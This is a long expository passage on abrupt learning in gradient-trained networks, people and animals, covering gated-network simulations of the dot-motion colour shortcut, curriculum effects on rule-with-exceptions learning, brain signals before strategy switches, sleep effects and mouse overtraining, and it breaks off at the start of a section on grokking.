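The first part measures error. The second penalises large gates, which is a form of regularisation. It is an L1 penalty, meaning that it adds up the gates' absolute sizes, and it pulls every gate towards zero with the same force however small the gate is. An L2 penalty adds up their squares, so its pull weakens as a gate shrinks. Löwe and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 0.07.

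After each trial, gradient descent changed all four numbers slightly. If e is the correct answer minus the network's total, the colour parameters changed by

Δw_c = α x_c g_c e + ξ

Δg_c = α x_c w_c e − αλ · sign(g_c) + ξ′

where α is the learning rate, 0.6, and ξ and ξ′ are fresh random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05. The same rule applied throughout training, and nothing in the program looked for new strategies or decided when to change.

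The networks resembled people partly by design. They had 600 trials of initial training, compared with 200 for people. Löwe and colleagues adjusted the motion inputs until each network matched one participant's accuracy at every coherence level before colour became predictive, and they chose the learning rate to match people's average speed. They did not fit the networks' behaviour after colour became predictive to individuals in this way.

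In that phase, 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly. Their accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 66% to 86% across the switch, which came after a mean delay of 175 trials (standard deviation 105). These delays were slightly longer than people's but just as varied. The close match between 46 networks and 49 people deserves less weight because the thresholds for the two groups aren't quite comparable. The networks' threshold came from 99 control networks and the people's from only 20 control participants, and the steepest slope in a large group tends to be steeper than in a small one.

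### Why multiplied parameters produce jumps

The mathematics is easiest to follow with one input and no penalty or noise. Suppose the product u = gw has to reach a target s, and the loss is ½(s − u)². In small steps, gradient descent changes the two factors at the rates

dg/dt = w(s − u) and dw/dt = g(s − u)

Each factor's speed is proportional to the other factor. When both are near zero, both barely move, even though the error is then at its largest. The product changes at the rate (w² + g²)(s − u). If the factors are equal, each square is equal to u, which gives

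du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed limit. Starting from a small value u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The curve is S-shaped. It reaches half the target at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s), so making u₀ ten times smaller adds ln(10)/(2s) to the delay. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes ln(9)/s, which doesn't depend on the starting point. If s is 1 and both factors start at 0.01, then u₀ is 0.0001, and the product passes 10% at time 3.5 and 90% at time 5.7. With u₀ ten times smaller, it passes them at 4.7 and 6.9, so the plateau is longer but the climb still takes 2.2.

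A single weight without a gate follows the equation dw/dt = s − w, so it changes fastest at the start and has no plateau.

The plateau exists because g = w = 0 is a saddle point. The loss surface is flat there, but the loss falls if both factors move in the same direction and rises if they move in opposite directions. A network that starts near such a point leaves it very slowly at first, then faster and faster.

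Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out this behaviour for much larger networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer could, but its layers multiply one another, and its error stays on long plateaus and then drops rapidly during learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes that adding even one hidden layer makes the problem non-convex, so the loss surface is no longer a simple bowl. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes how these networks learn the separate patterns in their data one at a time. In the logistic formula, a stronger pattern has a larger s, which gives it a shorter delay and a narrower transition. Saxe also helped build the network with gates, which is a very simple two-layer case of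 the same kind.

Multiplication alone isn't enough to make the switch abrupt, however. In the example above, the transition is more than half as long as the wait before it. Because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the starting value, a plateau twenty times longer than the transition would need u₀ to be around 10^−39 of the target. More layers help, because with three equal factors instead of two, a tenfold smaller starting value roughly doubles the wait rather than adding a fixed amount to it.

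The jump is also sharper because the network's answer depends only on the sign of the total. Accuracy can therefore be high once colour outweighs the noise, even if the product is still well below its target. If motion contributes nothing on a hard trial, a colour signal of 0.1 is enough for about 98% correct answers. That signal is only a tenth of its target size, but it is twice the standard deviation of the output noise.

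### Silent knowledge

For the networks' first 800 trials, colour had no relation to the answer, so the errors did not push the colour gate consistently in either direction, and the penalty held it close to zero. The colour weight had no penalty of its own. Because its update is multiplied by the gate, the closed gate removed almost all of its correction, and the random numbers added at each update accumulated. Over 800 trials, steps of 0.05 in random directions would move a weight an average of about 1.1 from its starting point. The actual colour weights had reached an average size of about 0.8.

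By the time colour became predictive, the weights had drifted to an average of 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the rest. The colour gates in both groups were still almost zero, so neither group's answers depended on colour. Löwe and colleagues call these hidden weights "silent knowledge".

A large colour weight lets a network open its colour gate quickly once there is something to gain from doing so, because the gate's update is multiplied by the weight. Noise was as likely to have made the weights negative as positive, but the sign doesn't matter because a gate can turn negative too. The weights weren't really "knowledge" at that point, because colour had carried no information about the answers for them to encode.

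Real learning about colour began when colour became predictive, well before accuracy changed. In the networks that later switched, the average gradient on the colour gate rose from zero to 0.06 within five trials, when the average switch was still 170 trials away. This is a clear case of hidden progress, but it is a difference between group averages, and Löwe and colleagues did not test how well it could forecast the switch of any single network.

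The update equations also suggest why so many networks never switched. Once colour is predictive, the error pushes the gate open with a force of 0.22 × |w_c| × |e|, where 0.22 is the size of the colour input. The penalty pushes it shut with a force of 0.07. Opening therefore requires

|w_c| > 0.32/|e|

If the error is 1, the weight must exceed 0.32. If motion already supplies half the answer, the error is 0.5 and the weight must exceed 0.64. The typical weight is 0.4 in one group, which is below this second threshold, and 1.2 in the other, which is above it. Below the threshold, the gate opens only if noise moves the weight or the gate far enough, which can happen early, late or not at all.

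An intervention supports this account. Löwe and colleagues took 99 new networks and set their weights to the average sizes found in the networks that had switched, without changing the gates. The share of networks that made a sudden switch rose from 46% to 71%, so a large weight made a switch much more likely but did not guarantee one.

### Changing the noise, the penalty and the size of the network

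Without noise in the updates, no network switched. More networks switched suddenly as the noise grew, and all of them did at a standard deviation somewhat above 0.05. That is surprisingly close to the noise level in the main simulation, where fewer than half switched, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact values. Noise in the colour parameters alone produced switches, but noise in the motion parameters alone had almost no effect. Noise in the weights had more effect than noise in the gates, as expected if the penalty keeps cancelling the effect of noise on the gates.

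Löwe and colleagues also conclude that momentary fluctuations matter more than accumulated noise, because the average accumulated noise was the same in networks that switched and networks that did not. But the average is a poor test, because noise pushes some weights up and others down, so it would be near zero even if every switching network had drifted a long way. The figures in Löwe's thesis suggest that accumulated noise does matter. When colour became predictive, the noise on the colour weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 among networks that later switched and 0.5 among the others.

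A stronger penalty made switches rarer and later, and the type of penalty mattered even more:

| Learner | Switched to colour | Mean delay in trials | Sudden switches with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49 of 99 | 130 | |
| Networks with L1 penalty | 46 of 99 | 175 | 18 of 99 |
| Networks with L2 penalty | 96% | 100 | 51 of 99 |
| Networks with no penalty | 99% | 70 | 78 of 99 |

With an L2 penalty, the networks still switched abruptly, but nearly all of them switched, most of them soon after colour became useful. This is because an L2 penalty barely pulls on a gate that is almost shut, so there is no threshold to cross and even a small colour weight eventually opens it. With no penalty, the networks started using colour even sooner, and more gradually. Both kinds ended up better at the task than people. The L1 penalty, which made the networks resemble people, also made many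 of them miss the shortcut. In the last block before the experimenters revealed the rule, people scored 82% on the hardest trials and L1 networks 79%, against 97% with L2 and 100% with no penalty.

Löwe and colleagues repeated the simulations with a layer of 48 hidden units between the inputs and the output, again with a gate on each input weight. Sudden switches still occurred, so they are not unique to a network with four parameters. But the case for the L1 penalty is weaker here, because only 18 of 99 L1 networks switched suddenly, compared with 51 of 99 L2 networks, and the L2 proportion is much closer to the human one. The argument that only L1 reproduces human behaviour then depends mainly on how widely the delays were spread.

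### What follows for human learning

Some networks switched suddenly, after long and unpredictable waits, and others did not, though all learned by gradient descent with the same fixed rule of small adjustments. A jump in a person's learning curve is therefore not enough to show that the person has stopped learning gradually. Psychologists and neuroscientists have often argued that sudden insight needs a mental process separate from gradual learning, and Smith and Ell similarly concluded that people "descend no gradient" in rule-based tasks. These claims are wrong as general statements about what gradient descent can do.

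The claim that people learn the way these networks do needs much more evidence. Random hypothesis testing of the kind Bower and Trabasso proposed would also produce sudden switches after unpredictable waits, and some people would not find the right hypothesis before the trials ended. The networks also did not explain which people succeed. Each network was matched to one participant, but the networks that switched suddenly were matched to people who also did so no more often than expected by chance. Löwe and colleagues present the model as conceptual and leave open whether it would scale up to larger systems.

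Some people discovered the colour rule even in the experiment without feedback. They could have done this by noticing that colour agreed with their own confident answers on the easy trials. The network can't do the same as it stands, because its every update depends on the correct answer for that trial. It would need some addition, such as treating its own answers as correct.

The model also leaves out awareness. Most of the people who switched could say afterwards that they had used colour, and the experimenters could tell the others about it for the last block. The network can't report what it used or be told what to use, and Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour. They suggest that, contrary to what people assume, the sudden change in performance might come first and the feeling of insight follow from it. The experiment can't test that, because participants answered questions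 about the rule only at the end.

The networks also lack deliberate hypothesis testing, and it is harder to say how much that matters here. People had no reason to look for a second rule, so they may have searched much less than participants who know there is something to find. Löwe cites an earlier study with a similar task in which children discovered the colour rule as often as young adults, although they did worse on the task and on measures of cognitive control. This is evidence against deliberate search as the main route to the shortcut, but it does not favour gates and penalties over any other process that works without deliberation.

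## A rule with exceptions, learned by 207 people and 207 networks

In the dot-motion task, learners didn't need the colour shortcut, because judging the motion still worked. In other tasks, learners may find a simple rule that works most of the time and then need a fuller one to handle the exceptions. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* with 207 people and 207 small networks. Each network received the same trials as one of the people, in the same order.

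### The bugs and the training orders

Participants sorted eight bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, each of which had two versions. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. For example, round wings might mean "good" except on bugs with striped bodies and long antennae. A perfect score therefore required using all three features.

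Training consisted of five blocks of 48 trials with feedback. A short test without feedback followed, in which each bug appeared twice. Everyone saw 60 exception trials in total, but their share of each block depended on the training order:

| Training order | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-to-complex | 0% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| No curriculum | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
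| Complex-to-simple | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

Under the simple-to-complex order, someone who used only the simple rule would score 100% in the first block and 50% in the last, no better than guessing.

### Why the simple rule comes first

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple rules before more complex ones, even when the simple rules don't fit all the data. In this task, it follows from how the answer depends on the features. Let w, b and a stand for the wings, body and antennae, each coded as +1 or −1, and let the exceptions be the two bugs with b = +1 and a = −1. The correct answer is then

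y = ½(w − bw + aw + abw)

For the exceptions, this gives y = −w, and for every other bug it gives y = w. Only the wings have a term of their own. Across the eight bugs, the wings predict the answer 75% of the time. The body and the antennae each predict it 50% of the time, so a learner who considers one feature at a time has no reason to notice them.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck and Bauer, 2024) found that learning can start with an even simpler stage, in which networks and people ignore the input and match the overall frequency of each answer. In the bug task, good and bad were equally common, so this stage would look the same as guessing.

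Language models can also learn general patterns before particular cases. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed a small language model, GPT-2, through training. It began to distinguish verbs of giving from verbs of motion 50 steps before it began to distinguish verbs within either class. Grammatical patterns also emerged abruptly, one after another. Jian and Manning compared the model with theories of how children learn language, but did not test children.

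### How strategies changed

To track strategies, Rubruck and colleagues compared each person's answers in each block with nine fixed strategies, allowing for occasional slips. These included the simple rule, the full solution, rules based on the wrong feature, and always giving the same answer. If no strategy fitted well enough, they classed the person as responding at random.

Without a curriculum, the share of people using only the simple rule peaked at 47.6% in block 3, when 25.4% had the full solution. Accuracy on exceptions was 44% in the first block, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that people were using the simple rule, which gives 0% on exceptions.

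People using the simple rule had the full solution in the next block 30.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people using other strategies. The simple rule may have helped people reach the full solution, but people who find the rule quickly may also be better at finding exceptions.

Under the simple-to-complex order, 87.5% of people used only the simple rule in block 2. The share with the full solution then rose from 6.9% in that block to 70.8% in block 5. Under the complex-to-simple order, people drifted towards the simple rule as exceptions became rarer. The order also affected the final test:

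| Training order | People with full solution | Networks with full solution | People with simple rule only | Networks with simple rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-to-complex | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| No curriculum | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Complex-to-simple | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

Each network had 32 hidden units with random noise added to their activity, and gradient descent updated the weights after every trial. The 63 networks trained without a curriculum typically passed 60% accuracy on rule-following bugs after 48 trials and on exceptions after 144. All 63 fell below chance on exceptions at some point during training.

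Some of this resemblance comes from fitting. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise and chose the one that best matched people's average accuracy across all three orders and both types of bug. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order is more convincing because it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations. Compared as groups, networks and people trained in the same order had more similar mixes of strategies than chance would predict, but this does not show that a network's behavior could predict that of its matched person.

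Differences at test could also reflect what learners had seen most recently. When Rubruck and colleagues gave every network an extra block with 25% exceptions, the advantage of the simple-to-complex order on exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points. The disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so networks trained in that order could recover the exceptions within 48 trials. People had no extra block, and forgetting may explain much of their low score under the complex-to-simple order.

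### Compression and unlearning

Rubruck and colleagues propose that learning the simple rule makes the exceptions harder to learn. Each bug produces a pattern of activity across the network's hidden units. By the end of the first block, the patterns for all eight bugs lie almost along a single line from "good" to "bad", with the exceptions at the wrong ends. Losing information about the other two features in this way is called compression.

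Compression is slow to undo for much the same reason that closed colour gates blocked learning in the dot-motion networks. A feature that barely affects the hidden units gets only weak corrections from gradient descent, even if it would now be useful. On this account, training with more and more exceptions helps the network "unlearn" the compression.

Rubruck and colleagues measured compression with the participation ratio:

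PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the variance of the activity patterns along one independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 2 if it is spread equally over two. The ratio ended at 2.37 with the simple-to-complex order and 2.27 without a curriculum, a small but statistically reliable difference. Networks with higher ratios also did better on exceptions (r = 0.70). That correlation is weak evidence about the cause of the delay, because a network can't get the exceptions right without representing the other two features.

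Nobody measured compression directly in people, but their response times are indirect evidence of it. Without a curriculum, people answered exceptions as quickly as other bugs in the first two blocks, as expected if they were ignoring the features that mark an exception. From block 3 on, they took about 8% to 11% longer on exceptions.

### Changing what people expect

If compression is the obstacle, the simple-to-complex order should help most when a learner starts out more compressed. Rubruck and colleagues tested this with another 1,027 people and a matched network for each. Before the main task, everyone sorted a different set of bugs for 270 trials, half of them using a rule based on a single feature and the other half using an exclusive-or rule that required two.

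The pre-training had the intended effect on the networks, whose participation ratio was 1.09 after the single-feature rule and 2.93 after the exclusive-or rule. People's later performance also fitted the prediction. After single-feature pre-training, 41.7% had the full solution in the final block without a curriculum and 78.8% with the simple-to-complex order. After exclusive-or pre-training, the figures were 51.4% and 73.4%, a smaller gain. Among people pre-trained on one feature, those whose response times suggested the strongest focus on that feature benefited most from the simple-to-complex order.

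This experiment provides better evidence than the first because Rubruck and colleagues changed people's experience instead of only observing their strategies. But every group had some pre-training, so the experiment can't show whether the single-feature rule hurt learning, practice with two features helped it, or both.

A further simulation supports only part of the theory. Rubruck and colleagues froze the networks' hidden layers at their random starting values, so compression could not change. The benefit of the simple-to-complex order then no longer depended on the type of pre-training, which suggests that compression is why the type of pre-training mattered in the ordinary networks. However, the frozen networks gained about 11 percentage points on exceptions from that order, while the ordinary networks gained 5.1 after single-feature pre-training and 1.8 after exclusive-or pre-training.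 The frozen networks started with larger weights, so these gains aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the order can help a network with no compression to undo, possibly because exceptions made up half of the last block.

### Whether the change was abrupt

The bug experiment gives good evidence about the order in which people adopt strategies, but little about how abruptly they switch. Each strategy label covers a block of 48 trials, so a switch from one block to the next could have taken a single trial or several dozen.

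The labels can also make gradual learning look like a jump. The simple rule and the full solution differ only on exceptions, so the full solution fits better as soon as a person gets more than half of the exceptions right. In a block with 12 exceptions, going from five correct to seven can change the label. The accuracy curves use shorter bins of 24 trials, but they average over people, and Rubruck and colleagues, unlike Smith and Ell, did not align people's data by when they succeeded.

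In the networks trained without a curriculum, average accuracy on exceptions reached its lowest point around trial 70 and did not return to 50% until trial 139. Rubruck and colleagues describe the networks' recovery from compression as gradual, and the curve looks that way, but it is an average too and may hide abrupt changes in individual networks.

In an earlier experiment, the same group inferred strategies trial by trial. For *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 87 people sort bees over 48 blocks of eight trials. They measured a strategy's complexity by how often changing one feature changes its answer. A single-feature rule scores 1, and the full solution to the bug task averages 2. Complexity rose during learning in both people and networks. But the statistical method assumed that people jump between a limited number of distinct strategies, so it would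 have described even a gradual change as one or more jumps.

### Rules and memorised answers

Training examples also affect whether learners learn a rule at all. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) compared people with small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each trial showed a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven numbers. The correct number was always three steps clockwise from the matching picture in the ring. A learner could discover this rule or memorise the number for each picture.

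People who saw a new picture on every training trial later scored 86% on unseen pictures, which required the rule, and 7% on a memory test where chance was 10%. Another group, who saw one picture in 139 of 150 training trials, scored 17% on unseen pictures and 97% on the memory test. Transformers switched from learning the rule to memorising at about the same level of repetition. People's accuracy at the end of training did not depend reliably on the amount of repetition, so no one could have told from their learning curves who had found the rule.

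Training order affected people and transformers differently. People who saw varied pictures before repeated ones applied the rule better than people who had the reverse order, and remembered answers just as well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. This seems to conflict with the bug experiment, where the simple-to-complex order helped networks too. A likely explanation is that rule-following bugs still made up half of the last block, whereas the transformers' training switched completely from one type of trial to the other. Strittmatter, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found in *Curriculum Learning in Humans and Neural Networks* that, in a perceptual task, an order designed to hamper a small network also impaired people's learning.

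### Learning a second rule

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, give clearer evidence of a plateau before a new rule is learned. They taught 305 people, and a matched network for each, where plants belonged on a ring in summer and winter. Each plant's winter position was a fixed angle from its summer one, such as 120° clockwise. The researchers then introduced new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30° or 180°.

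When the angle was the same or 30° different, the networks' loss began to fall at once. When it was 180° different, loss plateaued first, and the networks eventually used twice as many dimensions to represent the plants. Holton and colleagues suggest that the plateau is the time the weights take to form these new dimensions. This fits the idea that learning is slow when a task requires directions the network isn't yet using.

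Networks that learned the very different rule did so more slowly, but they could still apply the first rule to the original plants, while those that learned the similar rule overwrote the first. People showed a weaker version of this pattern. In the group whose rule changed by 30°, 47.5% applied the new rule to the old plants. People whose rule changed by 180° did so less often, and their widely scattered first answers suggest they had to learn the second rule from scratch. Those answers do not show whether they, too, then went through a plateau.

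### Improvement without changing weights

Language models can also improve during a task while their weights stay fixed, by using the record of earlier attempts in their input. In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four language models from late 2025 a puzzle with seven levers and three ways to open a door, and compared the results with existing data from 80 people. People needed an average of 7.4 attempts to find the first solution and 3.7 more for the second. Claude-4.5-Sonnet improved just as sharply, from 7.2 to 2.6. Gemini-3-Flash improved less, from 4.8 to 3.3, partly because it found the first solution faster. All three solutions shared a lever, so finding one revealed part of the others. The sharp improvement could therefore come from reusing that lever without understanding the puzzle's overall structure.

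## Brain activity before a sudden change of strategy

In the simulated networks that found the colour shortcut, the colour weights had grown large before accuracy changed. Neuroscientists have looked for similar changes in people, rats and mice by recording brain activity during learning. Brain activity could change gradually before behaviour jumps, in which case it could be used to predict the jump. It could also jump at the same time as behaviour, or keep changing after behaviour has settled.

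Much of this work relies on decoding. Researchers train a program called a classifier to distinguish, say, red trials from green ones by their patterns of brain activity, and then test it on other trials. If it classifies clearly more than half of them correctly, the activity carries information about colour, though the learner may not be using that information.

### A colour signal in the frontal lobe

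In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts* (2015), Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues scanned 36 people with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through blood oxygen. Participants saw a patch of red or green squares inside a white frame, and pressed a left or right button depending on which corner of the frame was nearest the patch. After 336 trials, or about ten minutes, colour also began to predict the correct button. The experimenters didn't tell participants this until eight five-minute runs later.

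On some trials the patch was exactly in the centre, so the button a person chose showed whether they were relying on colour. On others the frame never appeared and participants had to hold back their response, which let the researchers measure colour-related brain activity without a button press.

Eleven people switched to using colour. Each person's use of colour rose abruptly, but the average rose gradually because they switched at different times in the session. Schuck and colleagues trained the classifier on the last two runs, when everyone had been told to use colour, and tested it on the earlier ones. It could therefore succeed only if a person's brain activity already distinguished the colours much as it did when they were deliberately sorting by colour.

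In the eleven switchers, the classifier could decode colour from activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the midline at the front of the brain, during the two blocks before the switch (168 trials, or about five minutes). Areas further to the side of the frontal lobe, and the insula, carried colour information only after the switch. People later estimated that they had noticed the colour rule at about the time of the switch, so the signal seems to have come before they were aware of the rule.

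Schuck and colleagues also used the signal to predict who would switch. One block before the switch, they classified 73% of people correctly by counting anyone with decoding accuracy above 50% as a future switcher. This was statistically better than chance, but 25 of the 36 people never switched, so predicting that nobody would switch would have been right 69% of the time. The signal is more useful as evidence of what happens in the brain before a switch than as a way to predict who will switch.

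It is also unclear whether the signal built up gradually. Accuracy in classifying people as switchers or non-switchers first exceeded chance four blocks before the switch and was highest one block before. But this trend combines data from eleven switchers, so it may hide sudden changes in individuals.

### Whether the signal came first

To compare people who switched at different times, Schuck and colleagues aligned their data on an estimated switch point, much as Smith and Ell did with backward learning curves. The method used by Schuck's team selects the largest upward shift in a person's use of colour, so it will find a switch point even in random fluctuations. When they applied it to the 25 people who never used colour, the aligned average dipped and then rose, though the rise was smaller and briefer than in real switchers.

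This artefact can't easily explain the brain signal, because the switch points came from trials with a central patch and the decoding from trials without a frame. There is no reason to expect random fluctuations in one set to line up with those in the other.

Errors in dating the switch are harder to rule out. Suppose the colour signal appears exactly when each person switches, but the estimated switch points range from two blocks early to two blocks late, with all five offsets equally common. After alignment to the estimated switch, 20% of people will already show the signal two blocks before it, and 40% one block before. The average will rise steadily from before the estimated switch, although nobody's brain activity changed before they actually switched, and using separate sets of trials doesn't prevent this.

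Comparing brain regions provides the best evidence that the medial signal came before the switch. Errors in dating the switch should make the signal look early in every region, but in the lateral areas it appeared only after the switch. The medial signal also faded, and after the switch it no longer clearly separated switchers from other people. The difference in timing between regions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers chose the regions using separate halves of the switchers. However, the comparison depends on only eleven people who switched.

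Schuck and colleagues could also tell the two groups apart without aligning the data to the switch, by counting how often decoding succeeded over the session. Because this analysis ignores when people switched, it can show that the groups differed but not that the signal came before the switch.

### Information that people don't use

The classifier could also decode colour from the visual cortex of people who never used colour to choose a button, as expected, since they could see the squares. Successful decoding is therefore not enough to show that a new strategy is forming. The medial prefrontal signal is more informative because it appeared only in switchers and only near the switch.

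Six participants said they had noticed the rule linking colour and position but had chosen not to rely on it. *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change* cites such cases as evidence that changing strategy involves a voluntary decision. The opposing view is that practice leads to the change automatically. Schuck and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment that stopped people soon after they switched, and three of nine said they had noticed the rule only because they had already begun using colour involuntarily. People may therefore change strategy either voluntarily or automatically.

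Colour and the correct button always went together in the runs used to train the classifier, so it might have detected people preparing to press left or right rather than the colour itself. Schuck and colleagues reply that people rarely pressed a button on the trials they decoded. They add that preparing a response based on colour, before using colour openly, would itself be a sign of the new strategy. These are reasonable grounds for interpreting the signal as hidden progress, but they don't settle whether the region simulates the new strategy before the person adopts it, as Schuck and colleagues more specifically suggest.

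None of this shows that the signal helps cause the switch. When researchers enlarged the hidden weights in the colour networks, more networks switched. To run a comparable test in people, researchers would have to change activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and check whether participants switched earlier or later.

### Sleep and the chance of switching

In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) looked for changes during a break from the dot-motion task. They gave 90 people 50 trials in which colour predicted the answer, then 20 minutes to nap while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Participants then did another 400 trials before the experimenters revealed the rule. The researchers analysed data from 68 people after excluding 15 who had switched strategy before the nap and seven with poor recordings.

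| Deepest state during the break | People | Later switched to colour |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 18 | 56% |
| N1, the lightest stage of sleep | 22 | 64% |
| N2, a deeper stage | 28 | 86% |

Only the difference between N2 and staying awake was statistically significant. Löwe and colleagues had predicted that N1 would help most. They based this on *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, in which 83% of people who reached only N1 found a hidden rule in a number task, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who reached N2. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. Neither group of researchers controlled which stage people reached, so people who fell asleep more deeply may have differed in other ways.

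The spectral slope measures how steeply the power of the brain's electrical signal falls as its frequency rises. It was a better predictor than sleep stage of who would switch strategy, and people who later switched had steeper slopes. Löwe and colleagues examined the slope because deeper sleep steepens it and may weaken connections between neurons, somewhat as a penalty shrinks the weights of a neural network. They had not planned this analysis in advance, and the link to penalties in networks is speculative.

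These results concern who switches and provide little evidence about progress towards the rule. Sleep stage had no detectable effect on when people switched, and the spectral slope contains no information about colour. The improvement was still abrupt, with accuracy on the hardest trials rising about 25 percentage points within 15 trials. In the number task, solvers improved suddenly an average of 94 trials after the break, and the researchers found no evidence that they had implicit knowledge of the rule beforehand.

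### Neural jumps in rats

Recordings from individual neurons can show when a change happens much more precisely than brain scans can. Durstewitz, Vittoz and colleagues (2010), in *Abrupt transitions between prefrontal neural ensemble states accompany behavioral transitions*, recorded groups of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats. Each rat began with 20 trials of a familiar rule, in which pressing the lever under a light earned a reward. The rule then changed without warning, and only the lever on one fixed side earned a reward, regardless of the light.

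Durstewitz and Balaguer-Ballester (2010), in *Statistical approaches for reconstructing neuro-cognitive dynamics from high-dimensional neural recordings*, explain how the team measured the change. For each trial i, they calculated

Sᵢ = Dᵢ(light rule) − Dᵢ(side rule)

where each D is the distance between the firing pattern on that trial and the typical pattern under that rule, adjusted for how much the patterns normally vary. S is low when the activity resembles the light-rule pattern and high when it resembles the side-rule pattern. If the neurons changed gradually, S should creep upwards throughout the search for the new rule. In one rat, the estimated probability of being in the side-rule state instead rose from 10% to 90% in about two trials, around trial 74.

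The rats' performance often improved within a few trials too, and the neural and behavioural changes happened at nearly the same time in 11 of the 13 data sets. This is the clearest evidence that a sudden change in neural activity accompanies the sudden change in behaviour. Malagon-Vina, Ciocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Fluid network dynamics in the prefrontal cortex during multiple strategy switching*, found a similar pattern in rats navigating a maze. Neural activity was stable under one rule and shifted to another state when the rats learned a new one.

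To check that the jumps weren't chance fluctuations, the team compared the recordings with artificial data that fluctuated in the same way but had no lasting shift. In about half of the data sets, the real jump was larger than expected by chance, and the team could date it to within about six trials. That isn't precise enough to show whether the neurons or the behaviour changed first. In the other half, the activity may have changed gradually, or the recordings may have been too noisy to show a jump. The team also removed slow drift before this test, so even a clear jump doesn't rule out gradual change alongside it.

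Other experiments suggest that brain activity can change before behaviour does. Powell and Redish (2016), in *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex*, changed what rats had to do for a reward. Activity shifted after the rats had learned that the old strategy no longer worked but before they behaved differently. It also shifted before behaviour when rats changed strategy of their own accord. Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, found a pattern of activity that recurred after rewarded choices. It recurred reliably only shortly before rats abruptly mastered a maze rule, and it faded soon afterwards. Neither the shift between states nor the brief recurring pattern is a gradual build-up.

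A sudden change in brain activity also does not necessarily mean that an animal has learned a rule. *Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* describes sudden shifts in the same part of the brain when rats enter a different environment or when food appears. A rat that finds the right lever also starts to receive far more food, so some of the change in activity around that moment could reflect the reward.

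### Mice that had already mastered their task

Brain activity can also keep changing after performance has stopped visibly improving. In *Experience-dependent evolution of odor mixture representations in piriform cortex*, Berners-Lee, Shtrahman and colleagues (2023) trained mice to tell one target mixture of odours from hundreds of others. In *Do Mice Grok?*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) reanalysed recordings from four of these mice and compared them with networks that undergo grokking, where a network starts to succeed on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

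The mice reached near-perfect performance after eight days, then trained for another 18. Their behaviour barely changed during this "overtraining", but a classifier using activity in the piriform cortex, a region that processes smell, became better at distinguishing target from non-target trials. The margin, which is the distance between the classifier's dividing line and the trials closest to it, also grew. Kumar and colleagues measured it using the closest 1% of trials because single trials are noisy. A larger margin makes mistakes less likely on new odours that resemble the target, and mice with more overtraining did tend to do better on such odours later.

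Gradient descent keeps changing a classification network after its answers are right, because the usual loss is still 0.11 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 90%, and falls to 0.01 at 99%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that brains might similarly keep learning to reduce uncertainty or save energy, or because they still make occasional mistakes, but the researchers have no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

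Each session captured only about 15 to 20 neurons. In one mouse, the activity patterns for target and non-target odours became slightly less distinct. In another, Kumar and colleagues excluded the last few days of data because decoding fell far below chance while the mouse still performed well. They call their findings "suggestive rather than conclusive".

If overtraining changes how an animal represents a task, the change might show when the animal learns a new task. Psychologists have long reported that overtrained animals learn faster when the correct answers are reversed, although they disagree about how widely this holds. Kumar and colleagues argue that the animals can reuse features they developed during overtraining. Their simulation supports only part of this explanation, because it compared a trained network with an untrained one. Testing the rest would require comparing a network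 that has just mastered the task with one that has continued training.

A sudden improvement on unseen odours appeared only in another of the paper's simulations. A small network had learned its training odours by about epoch 1,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and its accuracy on odours similar to the target then rose abruptly during the next 8,000 epochs. It is unknown whether the mice improved in the same way, because they didn't encounter the test odours until after overtraining.

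## Grokking: delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered and named grokking in networks trained on modular arithmetic. In grokking, a network learns its training examples first and succeeds on unseen examples only later, as also happened in the odour simulation. Researchers understand grokking better than most kinds of abrupt learning because the tasks are small enough for them to work out how the trained network computes its answers.

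### The discovery

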